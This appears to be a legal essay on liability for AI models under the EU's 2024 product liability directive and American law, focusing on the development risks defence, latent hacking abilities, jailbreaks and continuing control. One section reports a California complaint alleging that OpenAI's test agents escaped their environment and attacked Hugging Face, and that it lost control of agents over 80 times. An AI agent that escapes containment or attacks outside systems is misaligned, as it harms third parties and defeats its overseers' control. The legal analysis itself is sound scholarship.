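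In April a federal judge refused to pause another lawsuit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, while a related state case continued. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he doubted the state case would resolve every issue. Both cases include strict liability claims, but the ruling did not address whether ChatGPT is a product. In October OpenAI was still arguing in a Florida federal court that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

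Section 230, the American law that protects websites from many claims over what their users post, has so far mattered less than many commentators expected. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that many early chatbot cases do not depend on it. Claimants who cannot show that a model is a product can still sue for negligence, but they must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

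### Three cases

Harm to a model's own user is the easiest case. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. If similar advice killed a user in Europe, the death would be recoverable damage, and asking a general-purpose model about symptoms is a foreseeable and lawful use. If the user asked for a safe dose and the model gave a fatal one, the claimant could also argue that this was an obvious malfunction. The developer could seek to reduce its liability if the user was negligent, perhaps by ignoring a doctor.

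The developer's best reply would be that the advice is information, which recital 13 excludes from the definition of a product. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), decided under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that bad health advice did not make a newspaper defective. The column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. But unlike a newspaper, which prints a fixed text, a model produces its answer by running software, and under recital 13 software can cause damage "through its execution". The claimant's reading seems better, because the developer's would exclude much of the harm that chatbots can do from the new directive. Courts have not yet had a chance to choose between the two readings under that directive.

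Claims for harm to strangers are more difficult. Europe lets any injured person sue, and Florida's supreme court extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976, but a stranger must still prove a defect and connect it to someone else's crime. OpenAI faces three lawsuits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University and argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. In one of them it also argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

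These defences would help less against a claim over the January model. Facts about firearms are easy to find elsewhere, but a working attack on specific software may not be. A developer can also foresee that some gang will try to misuse a hacking tool without knowing which gang. A patient injured in the attack would therefore have a plausible European claim if the safeguards were weak, though recital 46 would remain an obstacle.

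Proving what the model contributed may depend on records of its use. OpenAI has asked an American court to dismiss the lawsuits over the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). A California judge has since ordered the release of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). If the attacker had run a downloaded model at home, OpenAI would have had no record of the conversations.

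The January model could still be defective even if several rival models could have produced the same attack, because a whole industry can fall below the standard. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American negligence case in which a tugboat owner was at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none. A radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A rival model with the same capability but much stronger safeguards can help the claimant, because it is evidence of a reasonable alternative design. But the developer can argue that nothing better was practical if all the rivals have equally weak safeguards.

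Rival models matter most to causation. The developer could argue that the gang would have used another model, so the January model added no risk and made no difference to the hospital. The argument is reasonable if an equivalent was freely available and the gang knew how to use it. But if every developer could avoid liability this way, the injured patient would recover nothing from any of them, even with proof of which model the gang used. A court might therefore require evidence that this gang would have succeeded with another model at about the same time, not just that a rival existed.

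## When a defect counts as undiscoverable

A European court might find the January model defective because it could write working attacks and no safeguard reliably kept criminals from getting them. The developer could still escape liability by proving that science and technology, when the model went into circulation, were not advanced enough to reveal the defect. Article 7(e) of the 1985 directive provides this development risks defence. Article 11 of the European Union's 2024 directive keeps it in similar words and extends it through any later period in which the manufacturer controls the product. The leading cases concern infected blood and exploding bottles, and they leave real doubt about how the defence would apply to a language model.

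### The bargain behind the defence

European governments began discussing a common product liability law around 1970, after the thalidomide scandal. The European Commission's first proposal, in 1976, would have made producers pay even for defects that nobody could have known about. *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), an English High Court judgment on infected blood, recounts the argument that followed. In 1979 an advisory body, the Economic and Social Committee, warned that unforeseeable risks would be expensive to insure, which could discourage innovation. A few months later, the Commission observed that consumers would have to bear the risk of undiscoverable defects if producers did not.

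*The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (Izquierdo Grau, 2024) describes the directive's final text as a compromise between governments. The directive included the defence, but each country could leave it out of its own law. Victims were still better off than under the older law of negligence, because they no longer had to prove that the producer was careless, and a producer relying on the defence had to prove that it applied.

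That burden would be hard for an AI developer to meet, because it would have to show that no available method could have revealed the capability in January. Good test records would help, but they could also contain evidence that weakens the defence. Under Article 9 of the 2024 directive, a claimant with a plausible case can make the developer disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the model was defective. The developer could therefore have to disclose a message in which an engineer said that the hacking scores were still climbing when the tests stopped, which would suggest that further testing might have revealed the capability.

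### Whose knowledge counts

The United Kingdom put the defence into its Consumer Protection Act 1987 in different words, requiring the producer to show that a maker of similar products could not "be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission sued, arguing that this turned liability without fault back into liability for carelessness. The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), partly because no British court had yet read the Act in that way. It also explained that a national court applying the defence must look at the objective state of knowledge, including its most advanced level, and presume that the producer had that knowledge. The normal practices of the producer's industry do not limit what it should have known.

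A developer therefore could not rely on having a small staff or on never having heard of scaffolding. It also could not rely on every rival having stopped its hacking tests at the same token limit. Results from AISI and Irregular, publicly available since March 2026, show that a higher limit reveals more hacking ability. The knowledge may also come from another field. If security researchers routinely use a debugger to check whether an attack works, an AI developer can hardly argue that its own profession had not thought of doing so.

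The defence fails if existing knowledge would have enabled someone to discover the defect, even if nobody did. If any competent researcher could have connected the January model to a debugger and made it retry, the developer probably loses, even though no one did so until September. The developer has a better argument if the September program arranged familiar parts in a new and clever way, as the scaffolding that raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate may have done. The claimant would reply that all the parts were available. Patent courts face a similar problem when they decide whether an invention was obvious, and a judge might borrow their approach, though the European defence sets a higher standard of knowledge than that of patent law's ordinary skilled worker.

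The text of the defence does not mention cost. In *Commission v United Kingdom*, the Advocate General, an independent adviser who gives the court an opinion before it rules, wrote that producers can protect themselves against foreseeable risks by spending more on research or by buying insurance. On that view, a developer could not excuse itself by saying that hundreds of attempts at each hacking task would have cost too much.

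There has to be some limit on what counts as discoverable, however. If a capability was latent in January, some sequence of words would have brought it out then, and anyone could have typed them. If that were enough to make it discoverable, the defence would never apply to a latent capability. But people had no reason to type those words rather than others. The High Court of Justice quotes an academic, Whittaker, who made a similar point about medicines in 1985. In his view, the defence covers a side effect that nobody could have tested for, because nothing suggested that the drug might cause it.

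Developers have reason to test for hacking, and most do. The prompt that made GPT-3 reason step by step fits Whittaker's example better, because few people had reason to expect it to make much difference. If a prompt like that had exposed a dangerous ability, the developer would have had a respectable defence.

The Advocate General also thought that the defence could fail if even one scientist had said that the product might be dangerous. The risk would then be foreseeable, even if all other scientists disagreed, because an isolated opinion sometimes turns out to be right. The European Court of Justice did not expressly adopt this view, but both sides in the blood case accepted it as the law.

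If any published prediction of a danger were enough to make it discoverable, AI developers could rarely rely on the development risks defence, because some researcher, forecaster or blogger has probably predicted almost any ability a language model might turn out to have. A court could reasonably count only predictions that have some evidence behind them and describe the danger specifically enough for a developer to test for it. A paper showing that one model writes better attacks when given a debugger would meet that standard for other models of similar ability, but a blog post predicting that AI will one day defeat all computer security would not.

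### Methods that others keep secret

Knowledge counts against a producer only if it was accessible when the product went into circulation. The European Court of Justice left national courts to work out what "accessible" means, but the Advocate General had compared two hypothetical studies. An American university researcher publishes one in English in an international journal. An academic in Manchuria publishes similar research in Chinese, in a local journal that never leaves the region. He wrote that it would be unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know of the second study. Courts should ask how much opportunity the information actually had to circulate.

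This example no longer suits AI well. Izquierdo Grau points out that machine translation makes it harder to plead ignorance of foreign research. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.AI also build some of the best open-weight models, so developers have good reason to read what Chinese researchers publish. Mr Justice Burton, the judge in the blood case, had already remarked that if Manchuria were famous for a product, such as yoghurt, it would be a bad example of a place whose research the product's makers could ignore.

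He suggested a different example, unpublished research that a company keeps inside its own laboratory. He did not have to decide the point, so the suggestion is not binding, but it is directly relevant to elicitation because leading AI companies keep many of their training and testing methods secret. Suppose that in January a rival of the developer already had a private program that drew working attacks out of language models, but published it only in September.

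On Burton's approach, the January developer has a good defence. The method had no chance to circulate, and the developer could not have found it however much it read or spent on ordinary research. The Advocate General thought it unreasonable to treat a manufacturer as knowing about an obscure publication, so it would be odd to treat the developer as knowing someone else's trade secret.

A claimant could answer that the Advocate General's example concerned published work that travelled slowly, not work that companies withhold. The directive exists to compensate injured people, and courts normally read exceptions to such a law narrowly. If a handful of companies hold the best knowledge about AI, treating all of it as inaccessible would let the industry's secrecy protect each of them from liability. The private program also proves that the defect could have been discovered in January with the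 technology of the time.

Burton's reading seems better for a method that stayed secret, because otherwise the requirement of accessibility would mean very little. But few methods stay completely secret. The rival may have announced much higher hacking scores without explaining them, and other companies would then know there was something to look for. It may have sold a product containing the method, which the developer could have bought and connected to its own model. An outside evaluator may have had an equally good method and offered to test the January model. Each of these facts would make the knowledge more accessible, and the developer has to prove that the knowledge was not accessible.

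The claimant also cannot use the directive's disclosure rule to get evidence from the rival, because the rule covers only evidence held by the developer being sued. Unless a former employee talks or the rival publishes its work with dates, the court may never learn that the method existed.

Read literally, Burton's example is too broad, because it also covers research that the defendant keeps in its own laboratory. A developer could discover the hacking ability, tell nobody, and then argue that the knowledge was inaccessible. No sensible court would accept that argument, because whatever the developer's own staff had found was accessible to the developer.

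### A known danger that nobody could detect

For AI, the most important dispute is whether the general danger or the defect in the particular item must have been undiscoverable. Producers sometimes know that a type of product can be dangerous but cannot tell which items are defective. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a mineral water bottle that had exploded because of a crack that inspection could not reveal. It held that the defence applies only if no one could yet detect the product's potential danger. People in the trade had long known that reusable bottles of fizzy water could explode, so the bottler was liable.

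The English blood case raised the same issue on a larger scale, for 114 people who caught hepatitis C from transfusions given from 1 March 1988 onwards. Doctors had recognised by 1975 that donated blood was infecting patients with something other than the hepatitis A and B viruses. But scientists at the American company Chiron identified the virus only in the spring of 1988, and a screening test became available in 1989. When the first claimants received their transfusions, the blood authorities could not have told which bags were infected. The claimants did not accuse them of negligence.

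Burton nevertheless rejected the defence. He held that the directive protects producers against unknown risks, and that a producer that keeps supplying a product with a known risk is liable for the resulting harm, even if it can't identify the defective items. The defence can cover such a risk only until information about it becomes accessible.

His judgment also discusses two foreign cases in which the producer won.

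| Where | Known danger | What nobody could detect | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Reusable bottles of fizzy water can explode | The crack in one bottle | Failed |
| England | Donated blood can transmit hepatitis | The infection in one bag | Failed |
| Netherlands | Donated blood can transmit HIV | A donor's very recent infection | Succeeded |
| Australia | Oysters can carry hepatitis A | The virus in the oysters sold | Succeeded |

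Burton gave these two decisions little weight. It was unclear whether the lawyers in the Dutch case had argued the point, and the Australian statute refers to "that defect" in the particular goods. *Commission v United Kingdom* did not address the issue, so courts in other European countries are free to disagree with him.

A claimant could use the blood case to argue that the January developer released its model with a known risk and must pay when that risk materialises. AI companies know that their tests miss some dangerous abilities, and at least one has acknowledged this in its own safety framework. On this argument, it doesn't matter that nobody knew exactly what the January model could do, just as it didn't matter in the blood case that nobody had identified the hepatitis C virus. Izquierdo Grau similarly argues that unpredictability is an implicit risk of every product containing AI,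 so a producer cannot call it unknown. His main example is the self-driving car, which responds to new situations on its own, but the argument extends easily to a model with hidden abilities.

The developer can answer that if general knowledge of a risk were enough to defeat the defence, the defence would never protect a medicine, because drug makers have always known that a new medicine may have side effects that trials missed. Yet debate over the defence grew largely out of harm from medicines. Doctors also knew that blood transfusions could cause hepatitis before anyone found the virus, and by 1985 an American researcher had found that 7–12% of transfusion patients in the United States still developed it. An insurer can use a figure like that to set a premium, but can do much less with a warning that a model may have some harmful ability of unknown kind and likelihood. The cost of insuring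 unforeseeable risks was one of the original reasons for the defence.

The January model also differs from the infected blood. Most bags were clean, and Burton treated the infected ones as faulty members of a series. Every copy of the model has the same weights, so either all copies have the hacking ability or none do. The model is therefore more like a new drug with an unsuspected side effect than an infected bag from a mostly clean supply. The claimant could argue that the relevant series is language models in general, a few of which turn out to be more dangerous than their tests suggested. But Burton compared a product with others of the same type or series from the same producer, and successive models from one company are meant to differ from each other.

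The best solution is probably to ask whether people knew of the particular kind of danger. A general warning about hidden abilities would not defeat the defence, but knowledge that models of this size and type often hack better than their first tests suggest would. By 2026 such knowledge was public, so the January developer would probably lose on hacking. A developer would have a much better chance if its model turned out to be dangerous in a way that nobody had thought to test for. Awkwardly, the more thoroughly researchers list the possible dangers of AI, the fewer of them the defence will cover. The directive seems to intend this, since it protects producers only while a danger remains unknown.

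Jailbreaks are an easier case because developers know that trained refusals fail against some requests, just as bottlers knew that some bottles had cracks, even though they cannot find every failure in advance. In *Richardson*, an earlier English case that Burton cites, the judge said that the defence does not protect a producer against a defect "of a known character" merely because no test reveals it every time. A developer that relied on refusals to block a capability it knew about would therefore find it very hard to use the defence, however original the jailbreak was.

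Claimants benefit from describing the defect as something already known, such as the lack of a filter on hacking requests, which the developer knew about in January. The developer would reply that the missing filter made the model unsafe only because of an ability that nobody could have found. The wording of the 2024 directive may help the developer. The old text refers to discovering the "existence of the defect", while the new one refers to whether "the defectiveness could be discovered". This suggests that a defect counts as discoverable only if someone could have seen that the model was unsafe, not merely that it lacked a feature.

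### Countries that exclude the defence

The defence is not available everywhere in the European Union. Under the 1985 directive, Luxembourg and Finland excluded it for all products. Spain excluded it for medicines and food, France for blood products and Germany for pharmaceuticals. The Spanish, French and German exclusions would not cover a language model, so a hospital patient harmed by one could lose in Spain because the developer can use the defence, but win in Finland.

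The Commission's 2022 proposal would have abolished these exclusions. According to Izquierdo Grau, the member states' governments then pressed for the right to keep them, and Article 18 of the final directive largely lets them do so. A country may keep an existing exclusion if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. It is not entirely clear whether older exclusions extend to software, because governments adopted them before the directive expressly included it. An exclusion for all products presumably would.

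Article 18 also allows new exclusions, on stricter terms. Each must apply only to specific categories of products, serve a public interest and go no further than necessary. A country proposing one has to send its draft and its reasons to the Commission, then wait six months or until the Commission gives an opinion, whichever comes first. A government could use this procedure to remove the defence for general-purpose AI models, or for models above a certain level of hacking ability. It would have to explain why AI developers should bear unknown risks when, for instance, the makers of new industrial chemicals do not. One possible reason is that a developer chooses when to release a model, knowing that it has not fully measured the model's abilities.

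Differences between countries over whether to exclude the defence matter less for AI than for most products, because a developer usually offers the same model across the Union. If even one large country excluded the defence, the developer would have to insure against claims there or withhold the model from that country.

### The American rule

American lawyers call the same problem "state of the art", and it comes up mostly in cases about missing warnings. New Jersey's highest court gave two very different answers to it within about two years.

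The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982) combined six cases brought by workers exposed to asbestos, some since the 1930s, and by their families. The manufacturers argued that until the 1960s nobody could have known that the dust was dangerous at the levels found in places such as shipyards. The workers disputed this, but the court assumed it was true and struck out the defence anyway. It reasoned that strict liability depends on whether the product was safe, and that the state of the art is relevant only to whether the company was to blame. The court quoted the law professor Keeton, who saw no reason why a company should pay for a danger that only a genius could have discovered but not for an equal danger that nobody could have. Under this rule the January developer would lose even if nobody could have elicited the hacking ability before September.

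The New Jersey Supreme Court retreated from *Beshada* in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's teeth had turned grey after her father, a doctor, gave her the antibiotic Declomycin when she was a small child, between 1960 and 1963. The manufacturer had given no warning and said it had not known of the side effect. The court held that drug makers must warn of dangers they know of, or should know of from "reasonably obtainable or available knowledge". It put the burden on the manufacturer to prove that the information was not reasonably obtainable, according to a passage quoted in the New Jersey Courts' *Charge 5.40D-4*, a model jury instruction. *Beshada* still applied to asbestos, and the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey held in *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986) that asbestos makers still could not use the defence.

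The evidence in *Feldman* resembles what a court might hear about an AI model. A 1956 study had found that tetracyclines, the drug family that includes Declomycin, build up in the growing bones and teeth of mice. In 1959 another researcher reported dark stains in 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had taken massive doses. Feldman's expert said that the company should have started investigating in 1956. The company's expert replied that these children were unusual and that only a controlled study could have settled the matter.

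In a case about elicitation, the early warning sign might be a hacking score that was still rising when the test reached its token limit, or a much better result that someone had obtained by testing a similar model with an unusually large budget. The developer would argue that neither proved anything about normal use, while the claimant would argue that both were reasons to run more tests before release.

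Most states now follow something like *Feldman*, often without shifting the burden of proof to the manufacturer. In *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare* (1998), a silicone breast implant case, the highest court of Massachusetts abandoned its old rule that a manufacturer is presumed to know every risk of its product. Under the new rule, a manufacturer must warn only of risks that are reasonably foreseeable at the time of sale or that reasonable testing could reveal. The court still held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in the field. The implant maker lost despite the new rule because the jury had also found it negligent.

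The expert standard prevents a company from pleading its own ignorance. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an influential asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must keep up with scientific discoveries and test its own product. The *Restatement (Third)* likewise treats sellers as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed. A developer that skipped an ordinary test therefore could not plead ignorance of what the test would have shown.

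The European and American rules often lead to the same result, but they differ when a test was possible but very expensive. The table compares the likely results, leaving aside the *Beshada* rule and countries that exclude the defence.

| Why the developer missed the ability | Europe | Most American states |
|---|---|---|
| It did not use a well-known, affordable method | Defence fails | No excuse |
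| The known method cost more than a careful company would spend | Defence probably fails | Possible excuse |
| A rival kept the only method secret | Defence probably succeeds | Probable excuse |
| Nobody had invented the method | Defence succeeds, unless the court treats hidden abilities of this kind as a known risk | Probable excuse |

Claimants in the United States must usually prove what reasonable testing would have found, which is difficult without access to the company's models and records, whereas in Europe the burden of proof on this point falls on the developer.

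### California's suit against OpenAI

An American court may soon have to decide what an AI developer should have foreseen. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents, running on experimental models, escaped a test environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has since admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

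California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew were dangerous, without proper oversight, in an environment with known kinds of weakness. Its evidence includes OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade. If the court accepts that general warnings help show a company could foresee a particular attack, other claimants will quote developers' safety frameworks in the same way.

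Unlike the January example, this case concerns agents under evaluation, not a model that the public could use, and the state says that OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards for the tests. OpenAI also knew that the models could hack, so the dispute is about whether it should have expected them to escape and attack an outside company. California is suing under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not product liability, and wants penalties and court orders. The 2024 European directive would probably not apply to similar facts, because it makes manufacturers liable only for products they have placed on the European market or put into service there.

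## How continuing control changes the defence

The 1985 directive tied the development risks defence to the moment the producer put the product into circulation. That suited a bottle of mineral water, because the bottler can do nothing about a crack once the bottle is in someone's kitchen. But the January model stayed on its developer's computers all summer, where the developer could have tested or changed it on any day. The European Union's 2024 directive addresses such products through the concept of "manufacturer's control". Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, describes its basic principle as "liability follows control", meaning that whoever can still reduce a risk should pay if it causes harm.

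### What counts as control

Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it adds a component, supplies an update or changes the product, or if it allows someone else to do so. It also has control if it is able to supply updates, directly or through another company. Recital 19 treats this ability as enough, although the article has neither "and" nor "or" between the two tests. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government's bill to implement the directive, joins them with "or".

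A developer still controls a model after release if it could change the model, even if it never does. Nearly every closed model meets this test, even one that runs on a cloud company's machines. A developer would have a weak argument that it "supplies" no update when it alters a model on its own server, because the directive expressly covers software used over a network, which is the easiest kind for a manufacturer to change.

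Control over the model does not extend to everything that people connect to it. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it. The researcher's September program is therefore outside the developer's control, even though it reaches the model through an interface that the developer provides. The program would come within the developer's control if the developer presented it as part of its own service. In recital 50's example, the maker of a smart television advertises a video app that buyers must download from another company, and the maker shares liability for defects in the app.

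### When a court judges the model's safety

Article 7(2)(e) requires courts to consider the moment when a product reached the market or, if the manufacturer kept control of it, the moment when it left that control. A closed model is still under the manufacturer's control when the gang attacks in the autumn, and the article gives no date for this case. A court would probably use the date of the harm. By then the public might be entitled to expect more safety than in January, for instance because most rival models had begun to limit automated retries.

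In the directive, timing is only one of many circumstances courts consider when judging whether a product is defective. Section 8 of the German bill gives it a larger role by making courts judge defectiveness as of the release date or, if control continued, the date it ended. Wendehorst (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an expert opinion for the German parliament, doubted that this complies with the directive. She liked the solution and had once proposed it to the European Commission, which instead put timing in the list of circumstances. She expected only slight differences in practice, mainly over who has to prove what. She also called the definition of control one of the directive's weak points and warned that it might be inadequate for the larger role the bill gives control.

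### Undiscoverable at release, or throughout control?

Under Article 11(1)(e), the developer must prove that the state of knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect at the time of release "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". The "or" can be read in two ways.

On the release reading, the developer can choose either period, so its defence succeeds if nobody could have discovered the hacking ability in January. On the control reading, the "or" means that the period depends on the kind of product. For a bottle that leaves the factory for good, only the release date counts. The developer of a closed model must prove that nobody could have discovered the ability at any time while it controlled the model.

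The release reading follows the ordinary grammar of the sentence. Recital 59 and Article 18 repeat the same "or", so it is unlikely to be a drafting mistake. Article 7(2)(e) also sets a later date where the manufacturer keeps control, and the drafters could have copied those words into Article 11 if they had wanted the same rule there. A developer could add that it needs to know at release what risks it is taking on, because it cannot easily insure against risks that only later research will reveal.

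However, recital 52 describes the defence only in terms of knowledge during the period of control and does not mention release. A court could use the recital to choose between the two readings.

The release reading also makes the words about control nearly useless. Knowledge generally accumulates, so a defect that nobody could discover during months of control was also undiscoverable on the first day. Under the release reading, a developer would only have to prove that the defect was undiscoverable on that first day, so it would never need to prove the same for the longer period.

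The release reading produces an even stranger result when the defect arises after release. If a developer releases a model in January and breaks its own filter in June, nobody could have discovered the gap at release, because it did not exist. The developer would therefore escape liability, however obvious the gap was in June. That would defeat other parts of Article 11, which make manufacturers liable for defective updates.

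The control reading seems better for these reasons. It also fits Wagner's principle and the usual practice of reading exceptions to liability narrowly. Izquierdo Grau, writing about the Commission's 2022 proposal, went further, arguing that lawmakers should abolish the defence for digital products or courts should interpret it very restrictively. The European Court of Justice has not ruled on what the "or" means, and it may not do so for years, since the directive covers only products released from now on.

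The control reading needs a limit. Section 9 of the German bill ties the defence to what people could know when control ended. Suppose a patient dies in June because of the model's hacking ability, a researcher discovers that ability in September, and the developer withdraws the model in December. Read literally, the bill would deny the developer a defence for the June death because the ability was known by the time control ended in December, even though nobody could have discovered it by June. A court could avoid this by counting only what people could know up to the date of the harm, because later knowledge could not have helped the victim.

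### Defects that arise after release

Article 11(1)(c) gives a manufacturer a separate defence if it proves that the defect probably did not exist at release. This defence would not help with the January model's latent hacking ability, which was in the weights from the start. It could otherwise help a developer whose model became defective later, perhaps because the developer added a capability or the world around the model changed.

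Article 11(2) takes this defence away if the defect results from any of the following and the manufacturer has control:

- a related service, meaning a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions
- software, including updates and upgrades
- a lack of updates or upgrades "necessary to maintain safety"
- a substantial modification of the product

The maker of a car can still use the defence that its product was safe at release when the problem is rust or a badly repaired brake. A closed model consists entirely of software, so the defence covers almost nothing for its developer. If hospitals later connect old equipment to the internet and this makes the model unsafe, the developer probably cannot plead that the model was safe at release. It could still dispute that the model is defective. Article 11(2) does not remove the development risks defence, so the developer could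 also argue that nobody could have discovered the new danger.

The item on missing updates may not fit a hacking ability exactly, because Recital 51 explains it mainly in terms of cybersecurity vulnerabilities in the product itself, whereas the January model helps criminals exploit vulnerabilities in other people's products. However, the article's wording is broader, and "safety" could easily include the safety of strangers. The recital also excuses a manufacturer whose customers fail to install an update. That excuse does not help the developer of a closed model, which can install the update itself. Recital 51 says the directive creates no duty to issue updates, but Wagner argues that liability for failing to issue them amounts to one.

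Outsiders may also change a model. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. That person can escape liability by proving that the harm came from a part the modification did not affect.

The original developer remains responsible if it authorised the change. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own machines has probably authorised the changes they make. Wagner points out an inconsistency between the definition of control, which covers any modification, and Article 11(2), which mentions only substantial ones. He would hold the original manufacturer liable for every modification it authorised.

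### A timeline for one model

The dates below show how these rules apply to the January model if a court finds it defective, nobody could have discovered its hacking ability in January, and the country concerned allows the development risks defence.

- **15 January 2027:** the developer releases the model in the European Union.
- **1 September:** the researcher gets the model to produce working attacks but keeps the method private.
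- **20 September:** the researcher publishes the method.
- **4 October:** the developer finishes a filter that could stop the method.
- **18 October:** the gang uses the method to attack the hospital, and a patient dies because equipment fails.

The table shows whether the defence succeeds against a claim by the patient's family, and how the answer would change if the death had happened earlier. The last column assumes that the developer of an open-weight model lost control when it published the weights.

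| Date of death | Closed model, release reading | Closed model, control reading | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June, before the researcher's discovery | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 10 September, while the method is private | Succeeds | Probably succeeds, unless the developer had access to the method | Succeeds |
| 25 September, after publication but before a fix | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
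| 18 October, after a fix becomes possible | Uncertain | Fails | Succeeds |

If a death happened in June, the gang must have found the method by itself and kept it secret, and a criminal's secret is not accessible knowledge. But the developer of a closed model may have records of the gang's requests on its servers, and a claimant could argue that this information was accessible to the developer. A developer whose model people download does not face this argument, because it never sees their requests.

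The same reasoning applies to the death on 10 September. If the researcher privately reported the method to the developer on 1 September, the developer can no longer treat it as inaccessible, even though the method is not public.

On the control reading, publication on 20 September ends the defence. The developer might gain a few hours or days by arguing that the method had not yet had time to circulate, particularly if it appeared on an obscure website. The lack of a fix does not help the developer, because the defence depends only on whether anyone could discover the defect. The English blood authorities lost in a similar position. The developer of a closed model can at least shut it down until the filter is ready.

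The fix on 4 October therefore makes no difference to the defence on the control reading. It matters more on the release reading, because the family could argue that the defect in October was the lack of an update that the developer had ready, and that anyone could see this by then. The developer would reply that the real defect was the hacking ability, which nobody could have discovered in January. A court that accepted the family's description might hold the developer liable even on the release reading.

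The date of the harm may not always be the right date for judging what people could have discovered. Suppose the gang used the model to write its attack on 10 September but waited until 18 October to launch it. By the time the researcher published the method, the developer could no longer stop this attack by changing the model. A court might reasonably use the date when the gang last used the model instead, although the directive does not address the point.

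The open-weight developer's defence succeeds on every date because only knowledge in January counts. It is unsettled whether the ability to publish corrected weights amounts to control. If it does, the open-weight developer's position is much closer to the closed developer's.

Article 17 limits how long a developer is exposed to liability from new discoveries. The right to compensation expires ten years after release, which would be in January 2037, unless the injured person has already sued. The limit is 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Within that period, a claimant must sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Recital 57 gives the progress of science as one reason for the ten-year limit. A developer that kept a closed model running for the whole decade would still have to take account of ten years of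 new elicitation methods.

### Old models and updates

The 2024 directive originally covered products released after 9 December 2026, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of national laws by the law firm Reed Smith. The 1985 directive still covers only products released before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a product released on that day. The Union closed the gap in May 2026 by changing the date in the 2024 directive to 8 December.

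For models already on the market, the defence still depends only on what people could know at release, even if the developer has controlled the model ever since. A claimant may also struggle to show that the old directive covers software at all. Wagner describes a long debate among lawyers over this question, because the directive defined products as "movables", which many took to mean physical objects.

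The relevant date is that of the first commercial supply in the European Union, whether paid or free. If a developer released a model in America in November 2026 but didn't offer it in Europe until January 2027, the new rules would apply. The date is less clear when a European customer first subscribes in 2027 to a closed model that other Europeans have used since November 2026. The November date probably counts for everyone, because a hosted model is more like a single machine that many people use than like cars leaving a factory, each of which is a separate product with its own date.

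An update that counts as a "substantial modification" can turn an old model into a new product. Courts must first look at product safety law for a definition. If that law sets no threshold, Article 4(18) requires the update to change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment. The update must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the existing one or increase the risk. Recital 39 seems looser, since under it a change in the risk profile is enough, but the article takes priority.

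A filter that blocks hacking requests would not be a substantial modification, because it reduces the risk, but further training that unexpectedly taught the model to write working attacks would be. If the developer had foreseen better hacking skills in its first risk assessment, it could argue that the same training was not a substantial modification, but the assessment would then be evidence that it knew of the danger. Discovering a latent capability does not modify the model, so the researcher's program could not by itself bring a 2026 model under the new directive.

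Under recital 40, a substantially modified model counts as supplied on the date of the modification. The ten-year period starts again, and the new rules apply if the modification is made after 8 December 2026. The defence presumably also depends on the state of knowledge on that date. If the developer substantially retrained the January model on 1 October 2027, it would have to account for the method published in September, even on the release reading. Developers that often retrain their models would therefore benefit less from that reading than its wording suggests.

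### What the member states have done

The directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress.

Germany has since modernised its product liability law. The Bundestag scheduled a vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, press release, 2026). The new rules will cover apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

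Austria is likely to be late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the consultation on Austria's draft had ended in November but that the government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

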